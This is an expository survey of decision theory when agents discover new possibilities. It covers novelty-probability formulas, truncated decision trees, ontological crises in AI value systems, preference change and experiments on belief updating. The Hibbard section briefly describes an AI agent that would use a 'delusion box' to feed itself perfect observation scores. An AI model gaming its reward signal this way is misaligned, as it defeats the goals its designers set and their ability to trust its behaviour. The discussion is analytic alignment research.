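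Schipper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility when it bets on these patterns, both before the first draw and after any sequence of draws. Its bets also have to meet four conditions:

- Two patterns are equally likely if they contain the same number of objects seen once, the same number seen twice, and so on, whatever the order.
- Every pattern is possible.
- The probability of drawing a particular known object depends only on how often it has come up and on the total number of draws.
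- The probability of drawing something new depends only on how many kinds of object have come up and on the total number of draws.

Schipper proves that an agent satisfies these conditions if and only if there are two numbers, α (at least 0 and below 1) and θ (above −α), such that after *T* draws of *k* different kinds,

P(something new) = (α*k* + θ) / (*T* + θ),

P(kind *j*) = (*n*ⱼ − α) / (*T* + θ),

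where *n*ⱼ is the number of times that kind *j* has come up. A larger θ means that the agent expected more novelty at the outset, and a larger α means that each new kind does more to make it expect others. With α = 0 and θ = 1, the probability of something new is just 1/(*T* + 1), a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

Suppose the commuter has recorded ten delays, six caused by accidents, three by roadworks and one by a closure. The table gives the probabilities for the cause of the next delay.

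| | Accident | Roadworks | Closure | Something new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, θ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| α = 0.5, θ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

If the eleventh delay has a new cause, the probability of another new cause falls to 1/12, or 0.08, in the top row and rises to 3/12, or 0.25, in the bottom row. The sense of ignorance can therefore shrink or grow under Schipper's formula, which, unlike Karni and Vierø's theory, predicts which will happen. The formula also satisfies reverse Bayesianism, since a new cause doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the old causes.

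Two bets are enough to determine α and θ. Suppose an agent that values every dollar equally has drawn one object of one kind and then two of another. If it would pay at most 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next object is of a new kind, and at most 12.5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next object is of the first kind, then α must be 0.5 and θ must be 1.

The formula relies on the assumption that every draw takes place under similar conditions. That may hold for the causes of delays over a few years, but not for a city that is about to rebuild its roads. The formula also gives no utility for the new thing, so an agent choosing a route would still need something like u(*x*).

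### Putting a value on what lies beyond the model

All these theories are about how likely a new outcome is, but people also discover new things to do. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, illustrates this with the story of Ulysses. Naive sailors thought they could either take a detour and get home late, or pass the sirens' island and get home early. The sorceress Circe told Ulysses that sailors who heard the song stayed on the island and died. She then told him that the crew could block their ears with wax, and finally that he could listen if the crew tied him to the mast. Each piece of advice added branches to his decision tree. Most philosophers treat this as a story about changing preferences, but Hammond treats it as one about a growing set of possibilities. Karni and Vierø leave anticipating new acts to future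 work, and Vierø's many-period model also keeps the acts fixed.

Hammond starts from the fact that most decision trees are too large to analyse fully, so the agent has to cut them short. At each cut, the agent estimates the expected utility it would find if it could analyse the missing part completely and choose well throughout. Hammond doesn't try to list the branches that might appear, even with a catch-all. Chess programs similarly estimate how good a position is without playing out every continuation.

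Once every cut-off point has an estimated value, the agent can work backwards through the tree, averaging where chance decides and choosing the highest value where the agent decides. Hammond extends his earlier argument for maximising expected utility in any finite decision tree to these trees by using the estimates in place of outcomes. After each decision, the agent discards the branches it can no longer reach, adds whatever it has since learned or has time to consider, and solves the new tree, so it maximises expected utility in each model it uses. Herbert Simon thought that people often settle for an option that is good enough. Hammond would apply that idea to the choice of how detailed a model to build, and have the agent optimise within that model.

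Suppose a company guarantees the commuter a 31-minute trip through the tunnel every morning for a year if they use no other route. The commuter analyses only the first month, in which the bridge averages 32 minutes. If they think they would average 32 minutes in the other eleven months too, they should sign. If they think something better will probably turn up, and estimate 30 minutes for those months, the average without the contract is (32 + 11 × 30)/12 = 30.2 minutes, and they should refuse. The two options are equally good at an estimate of about 30.9 minutes.

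The commuter doesn't need to know what might turn up, but should base the estimate on some evidence, such as how often new routes have opened in the past. Hammond recommends using whatever relevant evidence there is, however limited, and says that an agent who ignores future changes altogether will lurch from one model to the next.

### Looking for surprises

An agent may be able to make discoveries more likely. In the models of causal belief discussed earlier, agents experimented only to decide between possibilities they already had in mind. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its list of causal models is incomplete. It has a number *v*\* for the value of learning something it can't foresee, which includes everything that may follow from the discovery, and a probability ξ(*a*) that act *a* will lead to such a surprise. The total value of the act is

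ξ(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (value of *a* if there is no such surprise),

where the value in brackets includes future choices and the chance of surprises later on. The agent revises ξ as it gains experience.

Suppose the commuter's usual route is worth 90 and will not change the commuter's model of the local traffic. A back road is worth 80 if it turns out as expected, but has a one-in-ten chance of overturning that model. The commuter tries the back road if 0.1 × *v*\* + 0.9 × 80 exceeds 90, which requires *v*\* to be more than 180. If the usual route were worth only 82, *v*\* would only need to be more than 100. Halpern and colleagues conclude that acts with a low expected payoff but a good chance of revealing something new are attractive only when the familiar options are poor.

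The tribe that prays for the sunrise might therefore skip a morning's prayer if its members suspected that their model was incomplete, but only if they valued a surprise enough to risk what they believed would be a day without sun.

### Expecting to see things differently

If an agent expects its awareness to grow, its current beliefs should fit with the beliefs it expects to have afterwards. London and Mohseni describe a principle that Steele and Stefánsson call awareness reflection, which requires an agent's current probability for a proposition to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after its awareness changes. This extends the martingale property from new evidence to new ideas. Suppose a traffic engineer is about to tell the commuter about something the commuter has overlooked. If the commuter thinks their probability of a jam is equally likely to become 0.4 or 0.2,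 it should now be 0.3.

This requirement is much weaker than reverse Bayesianism. It allows you to become more confident that the film is a thriller when you think about its language, as long as you didn't expect new ideas to push you in that direction on average. It also allows your sense of ignorance to stay the same after a discovery. In the third row of the earlier table, the probability that a later morning will bring something outside the original list rises from 0.02 to 0.07. If such a discovery has a 0.02 chance of happening tomorrow, the commuter can offset the rise by lowering the probability to about 0.019 if nothing new happens.

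London and Mohseni apply the same idea to values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and each sees only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On further thought, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange gives both what they want. They have split the option of dividing the orange into finer options and found that they value these differently, without learning anything new about the orange.

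Their reflection principle for such cases is

U₀(*A*) = E[*q*u₁ + (1 − *q*)u₂],

where U₀(*A*) is the current value of act *A*, u₁ and u₂ are the values that the agent will give to the two finer versions of it, and *q* is the probability it will then give to the first version, assuming that it does *A*. An agent that expected further thought to make *A* look worse on average should already value it less.

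London and Mohseni prove that, given this principle and some chance that the two versions will differ in value, an agent gains on average under broad conditions by refining its values before it chooses. The reason is easiest to see when *A* is the act it would choose now. Suppose dividing the orange is worth 5, and the arborist expects to find one way of dividing it worth 8 and another worth 2, each with a probability of one half. The average is still 5, but the arborist will be able to pick the one worth 8. In general, the larger of u₁ and u₂ is at least as great as their weighted average, and greater if they differ and both have positive weight.

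As in Good's theorem, the gain comes from choosing after learning more, and the calculation leaves out the time and effort of thinking. The gain also depends on the agent controlling which version happens. If a coin toss decided who got the seeds, telling the two divisions apart would not by itself help the arborist. London and Mohseni also show that refining values can help where free evidence may do harm. When both sides in a zero-sum contest refine their values, it becomes, in expectation, a contest in which both can gain. In a standard bargaining model, refinement is expected to leave each party better off.

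### Is the number arbitrary?

Each of these proposals attaches a number, whether u(*x*), *v*\* or an estimate at a cut-off point, to something the agent can't describe. An obvious objection is that the agent might as well make the number up.

One reply is that choices reveal it. Hammond refers to work by Tjalling Koopmans and David Kreps on the preference for flexibility, in which people keep options open for reasons they may not be able to explain. Schipper mentions a study in which Piermont infers awareness of unawareness from people's choices between menus, which are sets of options to choose from later. If the commuter turns down the guaranteed 31 minutes, we learn that their estimate for the other eleven months is below 30.9 minutes, even if they can't say why.

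This shows that the number is a fact about the agent, just as Savage's probabilities are. But it is harder to measure than it seems, because an agent can prefer flexibility without expecting anything indescribable. The commuter may have turned down the contract because they had heard rumours of a new ferry. Even if they did expect something they couldn't describe, the refusal reveals only a limit on their overall estimate, which combines the chance of a surprise with its value. Separating the chance from the value requires special bets like those of Karni and Vierø.

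Revealing a number also doesn't show that the agent has good reasons for it. The same is true of ordinary probabilities, since Savage's axioms allow any prior, but evidence can correct a prior. Evidence can also correct an estimate of how often surprises happen, and Schipper's formula does this by counting them. The value of a surprise is harder to defend. In Vierø's model, no experience can change u*, so an agent that started out too fearful of the unknown would stay that way however many pleasant surprises it had. Without the axiom that fixes u*, an agent could learn from past surprises, but it would need a reason to expect the next one to resemble them.

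## Keeping a goal when the concepts it is stated in change

The discoveries described so far left most of the agent's utility function intact. The agent added a new outcome or split an old one into finer ones, and had to value only what was new. Dietrich's rule for revising utilities, for instance, covers outcomes that the agent conceives as it did before. But sometimes the new model contains none of the old outcomes.

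De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is stated in concepts that its new world model lacks. An ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The agent now predicts the world better, but it can't calculate its utility unless it finds a way to express the movement of atoms in the new terms.

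How much harm a change in concepts does depends on the goal. Suppose a commuter who wants to minimise travel time learns from relativity that the length of a trip depends on whose clock measures it. On a 20-minute drive at ordinary speeds, the clocks differ by about a trillionth of a second, so the commuter can go on minimising minutes. But an agent that wants to maximise the hours of pleasure in the universe, and can move people at close to the speed of light, has to decide whose clock to use when counting those hours, and its old goal doesn't specify one.

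### Mapping new states to old ones

De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal. Both ontologies are finite state models, in which the world is always in one of finitely many hidden states. Whenever the agent acts, the world moves to another state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the current state. The new state determines how likely each observation is. The agent has the same actions and senses in both models.

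A map φ gives, for each new state *t*, the probability φ(*s* | *t*) that it corresponds to the old state *s*. The new utility of *t* is then the average

U₁(*t*) = Σₛ φ(*s* | *t*) U₀(*s*),

where U₀ is the old utility function.

To choose φ, de Blanc's method pairs it with a second map, ψ, from the old states to the new ones, and tests how well each model can stand in for the other. The agent translates a new state into old states with φ, works out in the old model what an action would do, and translates the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. Corresponding states should also lead the agent to expect the same observations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures each mismatch:

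D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*x*) log [P(*x*) / Q(*x*)].

Here P is a model's own prediction and Q is the prediction obtained by translation. The divergence is zero if they are equal, and large if Q gives little probability to an outcome to which P gives high probability. The best pair of maps has the smallest total divergence.

In one example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table below shows the result of a computer search for the best maps. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, under which each old square is worth one point more than the square to its left.

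| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if only the right end counts | Value if each step right adds a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The new right-hand end gets the full value of the old one, as it should. A map that matched it with a middle square would score badly, because it would lead the agent to expect the wrong observation. The translation can't be exact, because the corridors differ in length. If the agent steps right from the new middle square, it lands on the fourth square, but a prediction made through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36 and the fifth 0.50.

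De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large ontologies. The search also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change would improve, so an agent that searched only once could have ended up with a different map and perhaps a different goal. A more basic worry is that the criterion depends only on what the agent can do and see. If a sealed box contains either gold or lead and the agent can never find out which, swapping the two states leaves every prediction the same. The criterion then can't determine which new state corresponds to gold, even if the agent cares only about whether the box contains gold.

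Another doubt is about how to value new states that fall between the old ones. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and then finds that there are really 100. If it maps each new position to an old one by dropping the last digit, positions 70 to 79 are all worth 7, and it has no reason to walk from 70 to 79. A probabilistic map can smooth out such steps, as it does for the middle square in the last column of the table, but only as a by-product of predicting well. One could instead look for the smoothest or simplest utility function that matches the old values on average, but the agent would then need a preference for smooth or simple utility functions, which its old one doesn't supply.

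An agent may not need to search for a map between its old and new concepts, because a new theory often comes with an account of how it relates to the old one. For example, the formulas of relativity reduce to the classical ones at low speeds.

In practice, de Blanc expects a programmer to give the agent probabilities for many possible ontologies and to have the utility function translated into each one before switching the agent on. Such an agent has one prior and one utility function from the start, so its choices over time can have an expected utility representation. It faces a crisis only if it has to adopt an ontology that the programmer didn't include.

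### Matching a description to a learned model

An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its own observations, since its senses stay the same when its beliefs change. De Blanc objects that people who build an agent want it to change the world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses a related danger that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau identified. If an agent that values observations has access to a "delusion box", which lets it choose what it observes, it will use the box to give itself perfect scores.

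In Hibbard's alternative, the agent first learns a model of the world and then calculates utility from it. Nobody knows in advance what the model will contain, so the designer writes the goal as a description, and the agent looks for something in its model that fits the description. For example, if the goal is for John Smith to be healthy, the designer might supply Smith's name, address and some photographs of him.

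In a simpler example, the world consists of three switches. The agent sees two of them, and its goal is to guess the position of the one it can't see. The visible switches usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two switches have only four combinations, too few to keep track of this cycle, so the agent infers that there is a third. The description "the switch it can't see" now fits exactly one thing in its model. The agent also leaves the delusion box alone, because it would guess less accurately if it stopped watching the visible switches. One of them shows where the hidden switch will be at the next step, and it departs from the usual pattern about once in a hundred steps, so the agent can't rely on the pattern alone.

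Unlike de Blanc's agent, this one never has to translate from an old model. Whenever it revises its model, it searches again for whatever fits the description. But the description may fit nothing, or several things. If the agent came to believe in a second hidden switch, it would no longer know which one to guess. Hibbard says that an agent that finds no match may fail, or may keep exploring for one. The designer therefore needs to know something about the world beforehand, but not everything, whereas the designer of a chess program knows all the rules of the game.

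In one sense, this agent has the same utility function throughout, because the same procedure always turns its history of actions and observations into a model, and the model into a utility. Its probabilities are less stable because, like Ortoleva's agent, it predicts with a single model and may switch abruptly to another.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two obstacles to describing a goal, with the example of an agent that is supposed to make diamonds. The designer may not know what diamonds are made of, since a definition in terms of carbon atoms leads to protons, then to quarks, and perhaps to something beneath them. Or the designer may know exactly what diamonds are but not how to find them in the agent's model.

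Some concepts in one model are guaranteed to be recoverable from another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a condition for this when two models make the same predictions about two observable things but explain them with different hidden variables. In each model, the hidden variables account for all the correlation between the two things. A hidden variable in one model is then guaranteed to be a function of the other model's hidden variables if and only if it can be worked out from either observable thing alone.

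The condition is sufficient because anything that each of the two observables reveals on its own is information they share, and all the information they share must come from the hidden variables. It is necessary because the other model might use either observable as its hidden variable, so the concept has to be a function of each observable alone.

Temperature meets the condition. In a gas at equilibrium, we can learn the temperature of the whole from any large chunk, and once we know it, examining one chunk doesn't help us predict another. An agent with a temperature goal could therefore recover temperature from its quantum model, provided that the old and new models make the same predictions about the chunks. This proviso matters because agents usually replace a model because it has predicted badly. But a concept can survive if the old model was right about the observations that reveal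 it, even if it was wrong about others.

### Values without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) questions whether values have to rest on complete states of the world. On the view Demski rejects, a world is a full physical description of the universe, and utility is a function of worlds. An agent that cares about beauty then needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks, and has to rewrite that function if physicists adopt a theory that replaces quarks with something else.

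Demski prefers Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's theory, in which the agent assigns probabilities and values to propositions. Propositions about tables have the same standing as propositions about quarks. The theory doesn't require any proposition to describe the world completely, because the agent may always be able to add more detail.

The values still have to fit together. If *A* and *B* can't both be true, and at least one has a positive probability, then

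V(*A* or *B*) = [P(*A*) V(*A*) + P(*B*) V(*B*)] / [P(*A*) + P(*B*)].

The value of a proposition is therefore the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the commuter has set off for the bridge. There is a 0.1 chance of a jam caused by an accident, which would make the trip 90 minutes, and a 0.2 chance of one caused by roadworks, which would make it 45. The value of a jam is

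−(0.1 × 90 + 0.2 × 45) / 0.3 = −60,

as it was before the commuter distinguished the two causes. The commuter could go on to split accidents by the number of lanes blocked, and so on without end, but doesn't need to finish in order to value a jam at −60.

Demski also argues that an agent can sometimes calculate the value of a proposition when it couldn't calculate the utility of a world. Suppose pressing a button is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. A computer checking a world day by day could never establish that the button stays unpressed for ever. But an agent can start with a probability of 0.5 that it will never press the button, 0.25 that it will press it on the first day, 0.125 on the second, and so on. After three days without pressing it, the probability that it ever will is 1/9, and the value of its situation is (1/9) × 10 − (8/9) × 10, or about −7.8.

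According to a review posted with Demski's essay, this works only for convenient priors. If a machine runs a randomly chosen computer program and presses the button when the program finishes, no algorithm can calculate the probability that the button will ever be pressed.

The review also objects that the theory doesn't specify what language the agent should use to form propositions, or how the values of those propositions should change as the agent learns. In the jam example, if the commuter decides that roadworks would make the trip 40 minutes instead of 45, the average for a jam falls to about 57 minutes, which doesn't match the value of −60. The commuter could accept the new average, reconsider the figure for accidents or assign accidents a higher probability. The axiom requires some change but doesn't determine which. If the commuter adopts a model with no concept of a jam, the axiom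 doesn't connect the old values to the new ones.

Richard Bradley has proposed a rule that fills part of this gap. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain in *Preference Change*, when an agent becomes aware of new propositions, its probabilities and values conditional on one of the old possibilities being true should stay the same as before. When an agent stops considering some propositions, it should adopt the probabilities and values it already had conditional on one of the remaining possibilities being true. In both cases, the agent carries over what the old and new languages have in common, so the rule doesn't help if a new model replaces all the old concepts.

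### Keeping one ontology for ever

On an opposing view, a Bayesian agent never has an ontological crisis, because it never abandons its ontology. If its prior and utility function are defined over arrangements of classical atoms, conditioning can only move probability from some arrangements to others. If the prior is rich enough, the agent will find an arrangement that accounts for quantum experiments, even if it is a contrived one, such as a vast classical machine that computes what every instrument should show. If the prior contains no such arrangement, the agent will become more and more confused. In both cases, its utility function still applies to every state it considers possible.

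This is right about agents that only condition, and it preserves the representation over time. But the goal may no longer be what the designer wanted. An agent meant to control a room's temperature might now care about the atoms in its imaginary machine.

A better choice of ontology would help. Someone who cares about people can treat each discovery in physics as a more detailed account of how people work, and no discovery about particles will remove people from the model. The problem remains when a better model drops the concept the agent cares about. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals may no longer make sense as a result.

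### When basic values change

Whether losing faith changes a believer's basic values depends on how those values were connected. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that one person may want to obey God because they want to do good and believe that God commands what is good, while another may want to do good only because they want to obey God. If both lose their faith, the first still wants to do good but no longer sees obedience as a way to do it. The second has lost the goal from which the others followed, and no further fact determines what should replace it.

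Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if it doesn't rest on the agent's other preferences and beliefs. Many changes of preference are not fundamental. Someone indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer the left one after learning that it has won, but only because they already wanted a winning ticket. News can cause a fundamental change without justifying it. A sociable person might lose all interest in parties after learning from a letter that someone they loved has died, even though the letter contains no information about parties.

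Economists have often tried to explain changes of taste as changes of belief. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that people who follow fashion have a constant desire for social distinction and only change their minds about which clothes provide it. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that such explanations are sometimes right, but object that they can require assumptions as arbitrary as assuming a change of taste. A person's choices may not reveal whether their tastes or their beliefs changed, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can produce the same choices.

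Franz Dietrich and Christian List model changes of taste directly, by tracing preferences to the properties that motivate the agent at the time. Suppose a student cares slightly more about having a great professor than about studying mathematics. The student prefers medicine, which has a great professor, to physics, which involves mathematics. If the student no longer cares about the professor, the preference reverses. But the model assumes a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, so Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that it captures fundamental change.

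In Strohmaier and Messerli's model, an experience changes an agent's preferences only if it is intense enough to overcome the agent's commitment to them. For example, two medical students prefer medicine to physics, with commitments of 6 and 8, and both experience a patient's death with an intensity of 7. The less committed student comes to prefer physics, while the other still prefers medicine. Strohmaier and Messerli present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. A test would have to measure an experience's intensity independently of its effect on preferences, which they expect to be difficult.

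None of this settles how an agent should choose when it expects its values to change. Pettigrew describes Erik, whose pension scheme will give him a trip to a theme park at ninety if he pays £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. If he values enjoying himself, he only needs to predict what he will enjoy. Fernando's case is harder. He now thinks it is important to give a tenth of his pension to charity, and he can make a binding promise to do so, but he expects that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

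Fernando could follow his present values, or ask which values he would prefer to have. Pettigrew recommends using a weighted average of the utilities of his past, present and future selves. Ignoring his past selves, suppose Fernando now values the gift to charity at 2 and the gift to his children at 1, and will reverse these values when he retires. If his present self has a weight of 0.6 and his future self 0.4, the gift to charity scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and the gift to his children scores 1.4, so he should make the promise.

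The average makes sense only if the selves measure utility on the same scale. Doubling both of the retired Fernando's utilities would represent the same preferences, but charity would then score 2.0 and his children 2.2. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to how utilities might be compared between selves. The weights are also open to dispute. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Pettigrew gives more weight to selves that share more of the agent's present memories, beliefs and values, but thinks that rationality places few strict limits on the weights.

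Fernando may not know what he will value when he retires. Pettigrew treats this as ordinary uncertainty, which the agent can reduce by asking people who have been through the change. If 40 per cent of parents value having children at 2 and 60 per cent at 4, someone similar to them can use the average, 3.2. The philosopher L. A. Paul objects that a choice based on other people's experience isn't authentically one's own.

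Someone who follows Pettigrew's advice maximises expected utility at each moment, using the averaged utilities. But the average can shift as the person's present values change, so they may abandon earlier plans and lose money to anyone who can predict the shift. Pettigrew argues that being exploitable in this way doesn't make a person irrational.

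## How people revise their beliefs

Psychologists and economists have run experiments and surveys to find out whether people revise their beliefs by conditioning, switching models or following reverse Bayesianism.

Molavi's theorem implies that someone whose beliefs look wrong may still have followed Bayes' rule, but with a false belief about how the evidence arises. For example, the gambler's fallacy is the belief that a coin that has just landed heads is likely to land tails next. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, classes it as a mistaken model of random processes. Someone with this mistaken model can still apply Bayes' rule correctly after every toss.

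### Learning from a signal

In the classic experiment, a bag contains poker chips of several colours. Participants know which mixtures the bag might contain and how likely each one is. They see a chip from the bag and report how probable they now think each mixture is.

Benjamin's review of these experiments finds two common errors. People move too little in response to the evidence, which Benjamin calls underinference, and they also give too little weight to the probabilities they started with, which is known as base-rate neglect. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, uses an equation that separates the two. In terms of odds, it is

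new odds = (old odds)^δ × (likelihood ratio)^γ,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the evidence is in one state as in the other. Bayes' rule sets both δ and γ to 1. A γ below 1 is underinference and a δ below 1 is base-rate neglect. Suppose the commuter starts with a 0.3 chance of a jam and hears a warning from the good station, which is four times as likely in a jam.

| | δ | γ | Chance of a jam after a warning |
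|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Underinference | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Base-rate neglect | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

Here the two errors bias the answer in opposite directions, so a commuter who makes both gets closer to the right answer than a commuter who makes only one.

Underinference can be consistent with Bayes' rule. Experimenters tell participants how reliable the signals are, but participants may doubt this, like the agents in Noor and Yang's theory. One of the main explanations Benjamin discusses attributes underinference to false beliefs about samples. Some people seem to think that the average of a large sample varies as much as that of a small one, so they would learn too little from a large sample even if they applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

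Base-rate neglect is harder to explain this way. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 1, a warning multiplies the odds of a jam by 6.1 if the commuter starts with a probability of 0.3, but by only 2.6 if the commuter starts with 0.7. The station is the same in both cases, so no single belief about its reliability fits both responses. If the commuter did hold those starting beliefs, these responses violate Bayes' rule.

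### Weak and strong signals

Underinference depends on the strength of the signal. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) point out that Benjamin's review lists 21 papers on inference from simple two-valued signals, with over 500 experimental treatments, and none used a signal that was right less than 60 per cent of the time.

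In one experiment, 500 people saw signals of 16 different strengths. Two states were equally likely, and each signal pointed to the true one with a known probability *p*, so the correct new probability of the state it pointed to was *p*. Participants revised their beliefs too much when *p* was below 0.6 and too little when it was above two thirds. The switch came at about 0.64.

On average, participants answered as though the log odds, S = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), were 0.88 × S^0.76. The table shows what this implies.

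| Correct probability | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from the fitted formula | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

A participant who moves from 0.50 to 0.52 in response to a weak signal, when the correct answer is 0.51, has treated the signal as about twice as strong as it is. Each such error is small, but someone who receives a steady stream of weak news could end up with badly wrong beliefs. Participants made the same mistake when they paid for signals. They bought more weak ones and fewer strong ones than would have earned them the most money.

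Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people perceive the strength of a signal imprecisely and adjust their perception towards a middling value. Consistent with this explanation, participants who did worse on a test of careful reasoning made larger errors in both directions, and practice reduced both errors. If the explanation is right, participants misjudge the strength of the evidence but may still apply Bayes' rule to their mistaken estimate. Unusually, they would be misperceiving a number that the experimenter has given them.

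### Inferring and forecasting

Surveys of investors and forecasters often find that people overreact to news, while laboratory experiments usually find that they underreact. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, show that part of the difference may come from what people are asked. In their experiment, a firm is either good or bad. Its monthly share-price growth varies at random around 100 if it is good and around 0 if it is bad. After seeing one month's growth, participants report the chance that the firm is good in one part of the experiment, and forecast the next month's growth in another.

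People's estimates of the chance that the firm is good should match their growth forecasts. If that chance is 57 per cent, expected growth is 0.57 × 100 + 0.43 × 0 = 57. But 61 per cent of the estimates underreacted to the evidence and 24 per cent overreacted, whereas 40 per cent of the forecasts underreacted and 53 per cent overreacted.

People seem to have used different shortcuts to judge whether a firm was good and to forecast its growth. Suppose good and bad firms are equally common, growth has a standard deviation of 100, and a participant sees growth of 80. The correct answers are then a 57 per cent chance that the firm is good and a growth forecast of 57.

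| Shortcut | Answer in the example | Share of answers about the firm | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting belief | 50 | 30% | 23% |
| Treat the firm as certainly good or certainly bad | 100 | Rare | 21% |
| Repeat the growth just seen | 80 | Rare | 12% |

Showing participants their own answers about the firm while they made their forecasts had little effect. Rewording the forecast question removed the gap. The new wording no longer resembled the figures that had led people to use the last two shortcuts.

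A participant who says that the firm has a 57 per cent chance of being good and forecasts growth of 80 is not using the same probability for both answers. They might still be consistent if they thought that high growth tends to continue regardless of what it reveals about the firm. But Fan and colleagues also found the gap when the forecast was about something that depended only on whether the firm was good, so false beliefs about the evidence don't explain it. The gap even casts doubt on whether people can be represented as maximising expected utility at a single time, since someone who acted on both answers would bet on the firm as if they held one probability and on its future growth as if they held another.

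### How much beliefs should move

Outside the laboratory, an observer rarely knows what evidence people have seen. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a test that needs only a record of someone's changing probabilities. A Bayesian who changes their mind must, on average, become more certain, so someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably not a Bayesian with correct expectations.

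The test uses two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the person's probability. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the probability, so it is greatest at 0.5 and zero when the person is certain. The martingale property implies that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If π′ is the next probability and its average is π, then

E[(π′ − π)²] = E[π′²] − π² = π(1 − π) − E[π′(1 − π′)].

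Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and reports the probability that both land heads.

| Tosses | Probability over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16 and always ends at zero, so it falls by the same amount.

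The next table compares three commuters who start with a 0.3 probability of a jam and listen to the good station. The first doubles the odds of a jam after a warning, when the correct response is to quadruple them, and halves the odds when there is no warning. The third multiplies the odds by 16 after a warning and divides them by 16 when there is none.

| | After a warning | After no warning | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty |
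|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underreacts | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Overreacts | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.171 | 0.152 |

Augenblick and Rabin show that base-rate neglect, like overreaction, makes beliefs move too much after a single signal, whereas giving too much weight to one's starting belief makes them move too little. The test therefore can't distinguish base-rate neglect from overreaction without more information.

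One person's record is sometimes enough to fail the test. Someone who starts at 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.25. If they eventually learn the answer, their total movement has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 5, because otherwise the average movement would be more than 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin use a more careful argument to lower this threshold from 5 to 2.69. But the test doesn't work if people report only an average, such as the inflation rate they expect. An expected value that keeps swinging between 0.01 and 0.99 would be strange if the outcome had to be 0 or 1, but not if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000.

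The largest set of individual forecasts that Augenblick and Rabin examine comes from over three thousand people who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell. People whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, so this seems to be a lasting trait. A computer program's estimates of the chances of winning during baseball games moved slightly less than their uncertainty fell. Price movements on a sports-betting exchange came close to matching the fall in uncertainty, once Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

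Someone can show excess movement without breaking Bayes' rule, because this test, like others that use averages, assumes that people have correct beliefs about the evidence. Suppose the person watching the coins believes that both are fair, but the first lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Average movement is then 0.9 × 5/16 + 0.1 × 1/16, which exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 53 per cent. This person applies Bayes' rule correctly but fails the test by a wider margin than the forecasters did.

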